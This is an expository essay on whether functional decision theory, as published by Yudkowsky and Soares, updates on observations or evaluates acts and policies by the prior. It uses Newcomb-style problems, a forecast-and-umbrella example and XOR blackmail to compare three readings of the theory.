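# Whether functional decision theory as published is an updateless theory

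## Decision theories, observations and policies

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed in *Functional Decision Theory* as a rival to causal and evidential decision theory, the two accounts philosophers had mostly debated. An agent who follows FDT treats her choice as the output of a fixed procedure and asks which output would turn out best. The three theories differ mainly in cases where someone has predicted the agent's choice or a copy of her is also choosing.

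An agent usually knows something about her situation by the time she chooses. On the ordinary view, she should first update, replacing her initial probabilities (her prior) with probabilities conditional on what she has observed, and then compare her options. Under an updateless theory, she compares them using her prior, whatever she has observed since. Whether FDT is updateless is not obvious, even to people close to the paper. In Bensinger's *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021), a published chat, Abram Demski of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the paper, said that FDT may or may not be updateless, while Rob Bensinger thought it was intended to be.

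### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

All the theories at issue share the rule that an agent should take the option with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome, and we can measure it in dollars here. An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. These probabilities have to depend on the option. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he may as well not study. He overlooks the fact that studying makes passing more likely.

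The theories disagree about what it means for an option to make an outcome more likely. The standard test is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already predicted her choice, put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted one-boxing, and left.

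| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under causal decision theory (CDT), she weighs what her act would bring about. Judea Pearl's work on causal models gives one way to make this exact. She uses a diagram with a variable for each relevant fact and an arrow from each cause to its effects. To evaluate an act, she *intervenes*, which is written do(act = one-box) for one-boxing. She sets the act variable to that value, ignoring whatever would normally have determined it, and recomputes only the variables it affects, directly or indirectly. In Newcomb's problem no arrow runs from the act to the prediction, so the probability p that the opaque box is full is the same in both calculations. One-boxing has an expected value of 1,000,000p dollars and two-boxing 1,000,000p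 + 1,000, so she takes both boxes whatever p is. The predictor can anticipate this reasoning and leave the opaque box empty, so she usually gets $1,000.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she asks how probable each outcome is given that she performs the act. One-boxers find a full box 99% of the time, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so she one-boxes. (Yudkowsky and Soares give $999,000 for the first sum, evidently a slip, since they give $990,000 for the same sum under FDT.) EDT does worse in the smoking lesion problem, where a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, so under EDT, at least in its plain version, she abstains and gives up a pleasure without reducing her risk of cancer.

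Under FDT she imagines a different output of her decision function, the rule that turns her beliefs and goals into choices. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. The displays match because both depend on the same sum, although neither calculator affects the other. They call this relation *subjunctive dependence*. It holds between a function and whatever computes or predicts its output, and it includes ordinary causal dependence as a special case. The agent performs the same do operation as before, but on a variable for her decision function's output, which has one arrow to her act and another to the prediction. Setting the output to "one-box" therefore makes a full box 99% likely, and the expected payoffs are again $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. In the smoking case she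 smokes, because a lesion neither computes nor predicts her decisions. When her act causes everything that correlates with it, the three calculations give the same result.

The do operation is harder to justify here than in the causal case. A function can logically have only one output for a given input, so an agent who supposes a different output is supposing something impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning, and regard the difficulty as technical. Barnett's Oxford thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, takes it more seriously. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so unless something restricts what the agent may infer, she could "show" that any act has arbitrarily high utility. But this problem concerns what subjunctive dependence is, and solving it would not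 tell the agent what to do with her observations.

### Three questions for a decision theory

As described so far, CDT, EDT and FDT differ only in the kind of dependence the agent should count when she imagines choosing otherwise, which is causal for CDT, evidential for EDT and subjunctive for FDT. Newcomb's problem tests little else, because the agent learns nothing in it beyond the description of the problem.

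When an agent makes an observation before choosing, two more questions arise. The first is whether she updates on it before ranking her options or ranks them by the prior. The second is whether those options are acts, such as taking one box, or policies, which are complete mappings from possible observations to acts. With two possible observations and two acts, there are four policies. An agent who chooses a policy then performs the act it assigns to the observation she has actually made.

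Theorists have combined the answers in many ways. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, crossed the three kinds of dependence with updating and not updating, and got six theories, each with its own formula. Barnett defends a causal theory whose followers choose policies and do not condition on what they observe. Some of the positions people have described are these:

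| Theory | Dependence | Updates first? | Options |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | causal | yes | acts |
| EDT | evidential | yes | acts |
| Updateful FDT (MacDermott and colleagues) | subjunctive | yes | acts |
| Updateless EDT (MacDermott and colleagues) | evidential | no | policies |
| Policy-based CDT (Barnett) | causal | no | policies |

A decision theory can be updateless without ranking policies. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory of 2009 (UDT 1.0) uses the prior to rank single acts, and only the 2010 revision (UDT 1.1) ranks whole mappings from observations to acts. Functional decision theory (FDT) clearly uses subjunctive dependence. The dispute is over whether it updates on observations and whether it ranks acts or policies.

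The kind of dependence a theory uses still matters when an agent does not update. Suppose two psychological twins in separate rooms must each cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. According to MacDermott and colleagues, an agent following updateless CDT one-boxes in Newcomb's problem because the predictor worked from her decision rule, so the prediction is an effect of that rule. The same agent defects against her twin because the twin's rule is not an effect of hers. An agent following FDT cooperates, whether or not she updates.

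Causal decision theory's evaluation of a policy also depends on when the agent is assumed to adopt it. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that if the predictor based its prediction on the agent's DNA at birth, a policy she adopts later has no causal influence on the prediction, so the theory again recommends two-boxing.

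One can write down almost any combination and compute with it, but *the entangled dimensions of decision theory 5* argues that demands for coherence across time tie the answers together. Some combinations also hardly differ in practice. MacDermott and colleagues found it difficult to construct a reasonable problem in which an agent who has updated does anything different by choosing a policy instead of an act. For causal theories, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* that intervening on the next act is equivalent to intervening on the whole future policy in problems with many steps. For evidential theories, the act and policy versions differ in these problems, since a policy for later steps can be further evidence about the world. In the exchange that Bensinger published, Joe Carlsmith asked for a case that separates an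 agent who updates but evaluates policies from one who is updateless. Demski answered with counterfactual mugging, in which a coin has already landed against the agent.

### How an agent who never updates can use a forecast

Refusing to update sounds like refusing to learn from evidence. An example with an umbrella shows why it need not be.

Suppose it rains on 20 mornings out of 100. A forecaster is right 80% of the time in both wet and dry weather, so he announces rain on 16 of the 20 wet mornings and 16 of the 80 dry ones. Carrying an umbrella lowers the agent's utility by 3 units whether or not it rains, and getting caught in the rain without one lowers it by 10. Without a forecast, she leaves the umbrella at home, because she then loses only 0.2 × 10 = 2 units on average.

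Now she hears a forecast of rain. If she updates, her probability of rain rises from 0.2 to 0.5, because 16 of the 32 mornings with such a forecast are wet. Leaving the umbrella has an expected loss of 5, against 3 for carrying it, so she carries it. After a dry forecast, only 4 of the 68 mornings are wet, so the expected loss from leaving the umbrella falls to about 0.6 and she leaves it.

An updateless agent keeps the probability of rain at 0.2 throughout, and compares policies over the whole hundred mornings:

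| Policy | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Always carry | 100 × 3 = 300 |
| Never carry | 20 × 10 = 200 |
| Carry only after a forecast of rain | 32 × 3 + 4 × 10 = 136 |
| Carry only after a dry forecast | 68 × 3 + 16 × 10 = 364 |

The third policy has the lowest expected loss. When she hears "rain", she looks up the policy's entry for it and takes the umbrella, as the updating agent does. She has made full use of the forecaster's reliability, because her prior already included how often forecasts match the weather.

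She could also reach this result one act at a time, by holding fixed what she does after a dry forecast and considering only the mornings with a forecast of rain. Her total loss on those mornings is 32 × 3 = 96 if she carries the umbrella and 16 × 10 = 160 if she leaves it. Dividing both by 32 gives 3 and 5, the same numbers the updating agent compared.

### When updating and prior evaluation agree

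The general argument is that same division. Write P(x) for the prior probability of making observation x, π for a policy, and π(x) for the act it assigns to x. Write V(x, a) for the agent's expected utility in the cases where she observes x and does a. Now assume two things about the act she settles on for x. It makes no difference to how probable x, or any other observation, is. And it makes no difference to her utility except in the cases where she observes x. Then the expected utility of a policy, judged by the prior, is

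EU(π) = Σₓ P(x) · V(x, π(x)).

The act chosen for each observation appears in only one term of the sum, so the sum is largest when each term is maximised separately. When P(x) is positive, it doesn't affect how the acts in its term rank, so the best act is the one that maximises V(x, a). An updating agent who has seen x maximises the same quantity. The best policy on the prior and updating therefore recommend the same act, or equally good acts, after every observation with positive prior probability. When P(x) is zero, the term is zero whatever the act, so the prior doesn't determine the act, and the usual formula for updating is undefined.

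This is a textbook result in statistics. In course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a decision maker wants the rule from data to decisions with the lowest prior expected loss. Rearranging the integral shows that she can find this rule by conditioning on each possible set of data and minimising her expected loss separately for each. Both assumptions hold implicitly there. The probability of the data depends on the state of nature, which does not depend on her rule, and her loss depends only on what the rule prescribes for the data she received.

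Adding a predictor to the umbrella story changes the result. Suppose a shopkeeper can foresee the agent's choices and gives her a present worth 5 on every morning with a dry forecast, provided that she *would* leave her umbrella at home after a forecast of rain. Never carrying it still loses her 200 over the hundred mornings, but the presents bring in 68 × 5 = 340, for a net gain of 140. Carrying it only after a forecast of rain still loses her 136. Judged by the prior, she should leave the umbrella at home. But once she has heard a forecast of rain and updated on it, she gets no present that morning either way, and she loses 3 by carrying the umbrella and 5 by leaving it, so she should carry it. The two verdicts differ because what she would do after a forecast of rain affects what she receives after a dry one, so the best policy can no longer be found by choosing the best act for each forecast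 separately.

A predictor may also control which observation the agent makes, in which case the weights P(x) depend on her policy. The act she assigns to an observation she never makes can matter to her if a duplicate of her makes that observation and her payoff depends on what both of them do. Cooper and colleagues treat predictors and copies together, as parts of the world whose behaviour is some function of the agent's policy. For an exact copy, this is the identity function. The dependence can be loose. In one of their examples, the predictor tosses a coin, then either simulates the agent or fills the opaque box at random. This predictor is right only 75% of the time, but one-boxing is still the better policy, with an expected payoff of $750,000 against $251,000 for two-boxing.

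Updating can make no difference even when a problem includes a predictor. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, the agent sees the same two boxes whatever she is going to do, so her only possible observation has probability one and conditioning on it changes nothing. Whether the two assumptions hold also depends on which kind of dependence the agent recognises. If she counts only the physical effects of her act, from the moment she performs it, both assumptions hold even with the shopkeeper present, because nothing she does on a rainy morning affects his earlier prediction. The two methods can also agree when an assumption fails. If the present had been worth 0.5, the agent would have gained 34 and lost 64 by leaving her umbrella at home after a forecast of rain, so she would have carried it under both methods.

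Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* makes the same distinction by which problems count as a fair test. In a fair test of an updateless theory, the payoff can depend on what the agent would do given any input. If the test is of an updating version of timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's predecessor to FDT, the payoff can depend only on what the agent does with the input she actually got.

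## What the 2017 paper says about observations

Yudkowsky and Soares give one formula each for EDT, CDT and FDT. The formulas for EDT and CDT condition on what the agent has observed, but the one for FDT does not. This omission is the main evidence in the text that FDT is updateless. Elsewhere they describe FDT in terms that fit an agent who updates as usual, and in two footnotes they say they would prefer the agent to choose a policy.

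### The formula all three theories share

They start from a general formula for expected utility. An agent should perform the act a with the highest value of

EU(a) = Σⱼ P(a ↪ oⱼ; x) · U(oⱼ).  (1)

The possible outcomes are o₁, o₂ and so on, and U(oⱼ) is the utility of oⱼ. The letter x stands for the agent's observation history, meaning whatever she has observed by the time she chooses. The hooked arrow means "if she did a, this would result", so P(a ↪ oⱼ; x) is the probability of oⱼ in the hypothetical scenario where she does a after observing x. She multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability in that scenario and adds up the results.

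All three theories therefore include x, but the formula puts a semicolon before it instead of the vertical bar that would mean conditioning. P(rain | forecast), for example, is the probability of rain given the forecast, and the rules of probability fix its value once the agent has a prior. The semicolon shows only that the probability may depend on x, and each theory has to specify how.

This openness is deliberate. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1999 that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms will want to maximise (1), given some set of constraints on the hypothetical probabilities in it. The theorem doesn't specify the constraints, and Yudkowsky and Soares treat EDT, CDT and FDT as rival proposals for what they should be.

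### Equations (2) and (3): conditioning on the observation

Under EDT, the agent conditions on her observation and her act alike:

EDT(P, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a).  (2)

P is her probability distribution, V is the utility of the outcome, and E(V | …) is the expected value of V under P, given whatever follows the bar. OBS and ACT are the variables for what she observes and does. "Argmaxₐ" picks out the act a that maximizes the expression after it. To evaluate an act a, she keeps only the possibilities in which she observes x and does a, and averages their utility. She does not consider acts with probability zero, because they would leave nothing to average.

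The formula for CDT is

CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x).  (3)

G is the causal graph, which shows what an intervention on the agent's act would affect. The agent now sets her act by intervention, but she treats her observation as before. Under either formula, when the agent in the umbrella example hears a forecast of rain, she discards the 68 mornings with a dry forecast and carries her umbrella.

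### Equation (4): changing the point of intervention

An agent following FDT needs a graph that also shows what depends logically on her decision function. Her formula is

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).  (4)

The expression FDT(P, G, x) has two uses here. On the left it is the act that the theory recommends. Inside the do operation it is a variable in the agent's own model, standing for whatever her decision function returns when given P, G and x. The paper underlines the inputs to mark the variable. The model thus contains a variable whose name refers to the model. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this circularity is harmless, because the agent can have a variable for the output without knowing its value, and a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how a data structure can contain an accurate description of itself.

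Equation (4) does not condition on OBS = x, so the agent takes the expectation over all of P, including the possibilities in which she would have observed something else. The observation appears only in the name of the variable she sets.

The omission of x from the FDT formula seems deliberate. The paper gives two other formulations of FDT on the same pages, and neither conditions on x. One uses an operator for supposing that a logical sentence is true, which the paper sets aside because nobody knows how to define it. The other, in footnote 9, is an evidential version in which the agent conditions on her function's output. The paper also explains the omission when it lists two differences between (3) and (4). CDT intervenes on the physical act, while FDT intervenes on the output of the decision procedure. And where CDT conditions on an observation, "FDT responds to observation by changing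 which node it intervenes upon". (A node is a variable in the graph.) An observation does appear once as a condition alongside an FDT intervention, as "OBS = full" in a worked example, but the arithmetic there does not use it.

The umbrella example shows how changing which node the agent sets can replace conditioning on the forecast. The agent's model needs two function variables, FDT(P, G, rain) and FDT(P, G, dry), and the forecast determines which of them controls her act. Suppose she hears "rain" and expects that she would leave the umbrella at home after a dry forecast. To evaluate carrying it, she sets FDT(P, G, rain) to "carry" and calculates her losses over all hundred mornings, on 68 of which the "dry" variable controls her act. The total is 136, the same as for the policy of carrying the umbrella only after a forecast of rain. Setting FDT(P, G, rain) to "leave" gives 200, the total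 for never carrying it, so she carries the umbrella. The probability of rain was 20% in both calculations, and the forecast affected her decision by determining which variable she set.

(4) and (3) lead to different choices once we add the shopkeeper, who gives her presents on dry-forecast mornings if he predicts that she would leave the umbrella at home after a forecast of rain. Under (4), setting FDT(P, G, rain) to "leave" also changes his prediction. With the presents, "leave" has a net gain of 140 and "carry" a loss of 136, so she leaves the umbrella. Under (3), she carries it, because she has already discarded the mornings when he gives presents, and his prediction would not depend on her act anyway.

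Near the end of the paper, Yudkowsky and Soares address the objection that an agent should update on what she has seen. They answer that she does respond to evidence, by changing where she intervenes in her graph. They add that she should consider that she might have observed something different if her act were different. They accept that she may therefore do badly in the world that matches her actual observations.

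They also write that an agent following FDT always acts as she would have precommitted to act, which supports the same reading. Before any forecast, the agent in the shopkeeper's town would willingly commit to leaving the umbrella at home after "rain". By (4), she leaves it at home even without the commitment. If she conditioned on the forecast first, she would want to break the commitment as soon as keeping it put her at any disadvantage.

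### Passages that suggest updating

Before giving the formulas, Yudkowsky and Soares describe how an agent would follow any of the three theories. She keeps a world-model M, modifies it to imagine each act, and picks the act with the best imagined result. One of their examples of M is a Bayesian probability distribution "updated on her observations thus far". If an FDT agent uses such a model, she has updated before she intervenes, so the P in (4) already reflects everything she has seen.

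This is weak evidence. The same list includes a collection of intuitions and an approximation stored in a neural network, so it is hardly a specification. The list also covers all three theories at once, and the paper says shortly afterwards that the theories differ in how they represent M. For EDT, the paper states that M is P conditional on x. It never states this for FDT, and conditioning M on x would make x partly redundant as a separate input.

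The analogy used to introduce FDT is stronger evidence. According to the paper, FDT is to subjunctive dependence as CDT is to causal dependence. A CDT agent conditions on her observations, so the obvious way to complete the analogy is to replace the act in (3) with the output of her function and leave OBS = x in place. The paper adds that the agent imagines changes in whatever depends on that output and holds everything else fixed.

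"Held fixed" is ambiguous when she has made an observation. The shopkeeper's forecaster ignores her, so the forecast does not depend on her decision function. Holding the forecast fixed could mean keeping it at "rain", which is what she heard, and then she carries the umbrella. It could also mean keeping its probabilities the same, with "rain" forecast on 32 mornings in a hundred, and then she leaves the umbrella behind. The do operation in (4) implements the second meaning, but readers could not tell that from the analogy.

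The sharpest apparent conflict comes after the list of two differences, where Yudkowsky and Soares write that FDT differs from CDT "only in what constraints it places" on the agent's hypothetical thinking. If FDT also handles observations differently, "only" looks wrong. But the constraints concern what would happen if the agent "made different observations and/or took different actions", so a rule about whether her observations may vary in a hypothetical could count as one of them. However, they then explain the difference purely as one between causal and logical constraints and don't mention observations again. A reader who took that explanation as complete would suppose that FDT and CDT update in the same way.

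The paper's account of when the theories agree does not help either. It shows that (2), (3) and (4) give equal expected utilities when the agent's act causes everything that correlates with it, apart from the decision function. The equation for this has no x in it. Even the original umbrella problem does not meet this condition, since the agent carries the umbrella more often on wet days but does not cause the rain by carrying it. The three formulas recommend the same act in that problem because of the earlier point about separate terms in a sum, which the paper does not discuss.

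### The two footnotes on policies

The paper describes an agent who imagines each act in turn. In footnote 7, Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version in which she goes through policies instead. They say that this makes a difference in "certain multi-agent dilemmas" but makes none in the paper.

Yudkowsky and Soares give more detail in footnote 16, attached to the remark about different acts and different observations. The agent intervenes on a node written as FDT(−), with the input left blank. She picks a policy, applies it to her input and performs the resulting act. They repeat that choosing a policy rather than an act matters only in multi-agent dilemmas, this time adding "so far as we can tell", but readers later disputed this claim.

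They do not write out a formula for this version. In the style of (4), the best policy would be

π* = argmax_π E(V | do(FDT(P, G, −) = π)),

and an agent who had observed x would perform π*(x). Choosing a policy does not by itself rule out updating, since she could condition on x before ranking the policies. But in footnote 16 she uses her inputs only after she has picked one, which leaves no room for x to influence the ranking.

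A policy maps observations to acts in footnote 7, but inputs to acts in footnote 16. P and G are inputs too, so a policy in the wider sense would also cover what the agent would do if she had different beliefs. Nothing in the paper depends on this difference, and the narrower sense is the usual one.

Equation (4) and the policy version differ in how they treat what the agent would do after observations she has not made. When she hears "rain" and applies (4), she sets only the output for "rain" and relies on her existing beliefs about what she would do after "dry". When she chooses a policy, she sets both responses together. In the umbrella example, her beliefs about what she would do after "dry" don't affect her choice under (4), because they add the same amount to both totals. They matter if the best response to one observation depends on her response to another.

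### Three readings

Anyone who takes the analogy with CDT at face value can put the missing condition back into (4). The agent then maximises

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a), OBS = x).

This is the *updating reading* of FDT. On the *prior-act reading*, she follows (4) as printed and uses the prior to choose one act for the observation she has made. On the *policy reading*, she uses the prior to choose a whole policy.

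| Reading | Options | Probabilities | Main support in the paper | Shopkeeper case, after "rain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updating | acts | conditional on x | analogy with CDT; "updated" world-model | carry |
| Prior-act | acts | prior | equation (4); the two listed differences | leave |
| Policy | policies | prior | footnotes 7 and 16 | leave |

Only the prior-act reading has its own formula in the paper's definitions. The policy reading rests on the formulation Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer, which they simplify to (4) for ease of exposition. The updating reading is the hardest to defend from the text, because its supporters must add a condition that Yudkowsky and Soares omitted from three formulas and gave a reason for omitting. Its best support is that the formulas don't specify what P contains.

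### What belongs in P and what belongs in x

Equation (4) specifies how an agent uses P and x, but Yudkowsky and Soares never give a general rule for which of the things she has learned go into each.

The paper's examples show that P cannot be a prior from before the agent learned anything. In Newcomb's problem, she has to find out about the boxes and the predictor's record of 99% accuracy. The paper puts all of this into P and treats the problem as one without observations. In one of its blackmail problems, the agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites and then receives a letter. The paper treats the rumour as background and the letter as the observation, although both are things she has learned.

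The closest the paper comes to a rule for what belongs in P and what belongs in x is a remark about notation, that x is left out if the agent makes no observations "during a decision problem". On this criterion, P would hold what the agent believed when the problem began, and x what she has seen since. But decision problems outside textbooks have no natural starting point, so the criterion doesn't settle where to draw the line.

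Whether an observation goes into P or into x can reverse what FDT recommends. Suppose the agent in the shopkeeper's town treats the forecast of rain as part of her situation rather than as an observation within it. Her distribution is then P′, in which the forecast is certainly "rain" and the probability of rain is 50%. She applies (4) with no x, setting the variable FDT(P′, G). Mornings with a dry forecast have probability zero under P′, so she expects no presents whatever the shopkeeper predicts, and she carries the umbrella. If she puts the forecast into x instead, she leaves the umbrella behind under the same equation. An agent can therefore follow (4) exactly and still update on anything she likes by moving it into P beforehand.

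One could close the gap by putting everything an agent has ever learned into x. P would then be a prior from before all experience, and the agent would judge each act partly by its results in worlds she ruled out long ago. That theory is much more demanding than one on which she must ignore a letter's arrival for the length of one problem. Nothing in the paper commits Yudkowsky and Soares to it.

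The agent's distribution P also contains more than evidence. In the 2017 paper's version of the smoking lesion problem, the lesion changes how much the agent enjoys smoking. Because P includes her utilities, she could have either of two distributions, and she cannot tell which. So part of P can be hidden from the agent who uses it.

In *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange with an anonymous reader published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Soares says he has committed to following FDT in all decision problems that begin in his future. He argues that even a follower of CDT should agree to do this, because the commitment can still cause predictors to treat her better. He adds that he has made stronger commitments about problems that began in his past. In his view, then, whether an agent should follow FDT does not depend on her having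 adopted it before the problem began. This concerns when she adopts the theory, and leaves open which of her present beliefs she should reason from.

### "Cheating Death in Damascus"

Soares also presented FDT in a shorter paper with the philosopher Ben Levinstein. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a workshop paper, give the agent's expected utility as

U(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(FDT(P, G) = a)) · u(o[a, s]).

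Here s is a state of the world, and o[a, s] is the outcome of doing a in that state. The formula does not include an observation, either as a condition or in the name of the variable. The paper says that the decision algorithm takes an input, t, but does not specify its parts. It also never mentions policies. In a footnote, it stresses that FDT tells an agent which acts to perform, not which algorithm to have.

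In another, more revealing footnote, they describe FDT as structurally very like CDT apart from its hypotheticals, then note that their favoured version has "a few more important differences", for which they cite Dai's 2009 post. That post presents UDT 1.0, so one of these differences is presumably that the agent does not update. The use of policies is less likely to be one, since Dai introduced them only in 2010. If that is right, they left updatelessness out of the workshop version on purpose, and the missing observation in its formula should not count for or against updatelessness.

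Levinstein and Soares (2020) published a revised version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* under the same title in *The Journal of Philosophy*. The manuscript that the journal accepted in 2019 describes the input more fully, as a list of whatever may affect the agent's decision, such as her probabilities, utilities and observations. Levinstein and Soares then drop the utilities and observations from the notation, because each decision problem specifies them, and arrive at the same formula as before. The manuscript still leaves out policies and keeps the footnote about more important differences, with its reference blacked out for anonymous review.

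Neither version includes the transparent Newcomb problem, where the agent sees what is in both boxes, or any other case where she sees a predictor's reward before choosing. Most of the examples give her nothing useful to update on. In the example that gives the paper its title, Death has predicted which of two cities she will be in and tells her that he is coming for her. He tells her this whatever she is going to do, so conditioning on it changes nothing.

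The exception is XOR Blackmail, in which an agent hears a rumour that her house has termites. An infestation would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether she has one, and sends her a letter if either she has no termites and will pay $1,000 on receiving it, or she has termites and will not pay. She receives the letter. An agent following FDT refuses to pay, because paying does not affect whether she has termites.

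The workshop version has this argument only in words. In the manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the authors add a calculation. Writing p for the probability of termites, they get

U(pay) = −1,001,000p − 1,000(1 − p)

U(refuse) = −1,000,000p.

Refusing is better whatever p is. The paper reaches these values by summing over four states, with and without termites and with and without a letter, although the agent is holding the letter. An agent who had conditioned on the letter would have dropped the two states without one, so the calculation fits the prior-act reading in this respect. But the payoffs fit it badly. If the agent is disposed to pay, she gets no letter when she has termites, so she should lose $1,000,000 in that case. The paper gives her loss as $1,001,000 because it subtracts the payment as though the letter always came.

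Soares gets this right in his exchange with the anonymous reader. If the agent's algorithm outputs "pay", he writes, she loses $1,000,000 in the worlds with termites, where no letter comes, and $1,000 in the others. An agent who reasons this way, he adds, is "not updating on the fact that they're holding the letter". In the explanations of FDT that the 2017 paper's two authors have published, this is the plainest statement of the prior-act reading. But Soares also defends refusing on a ground that any follower of CDT could accept, which is that paying has no effect on whether she has termites. MIRI also warned, in its introduction to the exchange, that some of his positions are stronger than FDT requires.

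The letter case also shows that the updating reading is ambiguous about whether the agent intervenes or updates first. Suppose she first intervenes on her function and then conditions on having the letter, as in the formula above. Given the letter, she has no termites and loses $1,000 if she pays, but has termites and loses $1,000,000 if she refuses. So she pays, which is what Soares and Levinstein criticize EDT for recommending. If she instead updates on the letter before intervening, her probability of termites is the same for both acts, and refusing is never worse. The order makes no difference under CDT, because what she has already seen cannot be an effect of her act, but it can matter under FDT, because the arrival of the letter depends on the output of her decision function.

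### What the authors and their colleagues said about UDT

Yudkowsky and Soares never use the word "updateless" in the 2017 paper. They list Dai's 2009 post among several works with ideas "reminiscent of FDT", alongside books and articles by academic philosophers. But Soares and Levinstein explicitly called FDT a generalisation of Dai's updateless decision theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT).

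*New paper*, MIRI's announcement of the workshop version, repeats this genealogy and adds that TDT "made the mistake of conditioning on observations". FDT, as TDT's successor, presumably avoids that mistake. In a note to the announcement, however, MIRI described FDT as an umbrella category that makes fewer philosophical commitments than UDT and is easier to explain. By then the name "UDT" covered Dai's original proposal, his revision and several theories based on mathematical proof, and FDT was meant to capture much of what they had in common. The note adds that MIRI researchers tend to hold further commitments about "updatelessness and logical prior probability".

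These two remarks are hard to reconcile. According to the note, updatelessness is something a MIRI researcher may believe in addition to FDT. Perhaps the institute was distinguishing between not conditioning on observations within a decision problem and the more ambitious idea of not updating on anything, including the results of mathematical reasoning. Both remarks would then be true, and the distinction would fit the unclear boundary between P and x. But the announcement does not draw it.

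The glossary to the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* still uses FDT as an umbrella term for "UDT-ish approaches", and Demski also treated it there as a framework for theories. Under the glossary's definite rule for UDT itself, the agent does what she would have precommitted to do without the benefit of any observations. Bensinger has given similar reasons for the new name. He thought "UDT" had come to mean too many things and seemed less likely to catch on. He also noticed that some people had begun to use "FDT" only for the versions of UDT that resemble CDT, because the 2017 paper explained FDT in terms borrowed from CDT, though Yudkowsky and Soares had intended the name for the whole family.

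Soares said another reason for not calling the theory UDT was a disagreement with Dai. As he recalled, Dai did not endorse the paper's use of causal-style graphs to work out what would follow if a function had a different output. Dai hoped instead for a method in which the agent conditions on the function's output, as in EDT, using probabilities that allow for uncertainty about logic and mathematics. Soares said he had tried to keep the formalism general enough to include this option, which is presumably why the evidential version appears in footnote 9. He believed the disagreement was also one reason Dai declined to be a co-author.

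The dispute was therefore about the kind of dependence FDT should use, and Soares did not mention a disagreement about observations. In a later discussion of UDT 1.1, he assumed that FDT does not update. He wrote that much of what he had once credited to choosing policies really comes from not updating on observations, and he gave FDT's refusal to pay blackmailers as an example.

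## Transparent Newcomb: choosing after seeing that the box is full

In the ordinary Newcomb problem the agent has nothing to update on, so the three readings of FDT agree. They can disagree once she can look into the box. Yudkowsky and Soares take a problem of this kind from the writer Gary Drescher. Both boxes are transparent. One holds $1,000, and the other holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor with 99% accuracy has put the million in if and only if it predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. The agent now sees that both boxes are full.

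Most philosophers think an agent who sees that the box is full should take both boxes. CDT and EDT agents do, but an FDT agent leaves the $1,000. Taking both boxes gets her $1,001,000, and leaving the $1,000 gets her $1,000,000. In the original problem, an EDT agent one-boxes because her choice is evidence about what is in the closed box, but here she can already see the million.

The problem is coherent because the predictor's rule concerns only what the agent would do on seeing a full box, and every agent has some response to a full box, even if she never sees one. If the predictor instead tried to fill the box for everyone who ends up one-boxing, an agent who took one box only when the million was missing would falsify every prediction about her. MacDermott and colleagues avoid such cases by requiring an accurate prediction to depend on the agent's decision rule, meaning how she responds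 to each observation, rather than on her act.

Under this rule, she should take the $1,000 if she finds the box empty, because her response to an empty box has no effect on the prediction. Demski, in *coherent care*, describes a different case where an updateless agent leaves the $1,000 beside an empty box because the predictor fills the box for agents who would do that. A commenter objected that the predictor should consider only the response to a full box. They disagree about how the problem is defined, and each is right about his own version.

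Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* notes that the predictor's record of success comes entirely from people who saw the million. People who see an empty box sometimes protest that they would have left the $1,000 behind if the box had been full, but nobody can check.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the transparent Newcomb problem is "precisely equivalent" to one from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent who values her life at $1,000,000 is dying in the desert. A driver offers her a lift to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 on arrival and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the agreement but detects lies with 99% accuracy. The question is whether she should pay once she is in the city.

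Followers of CDT and EDT would keep the money, since paying would gain them nothing by then. They know this while still in the desert, so they cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them there.

The payoffs do match, except that each payoff with the boxes is $1,001,000 higher than the corresponding payoff in the desert. Adding the same amount to every payoff cannot change which option is best.

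| Hitchhiker | Utility | Transparent Newcomb | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the city and pays | −$1,000 | Full box, leaves the $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Reaches the city and keeps the money | $0 | Full box, takes both | $1,001,000 |
| Stays in the desert | −$1,000,000 | Empty box, takes the $1,000 | $1,000 |

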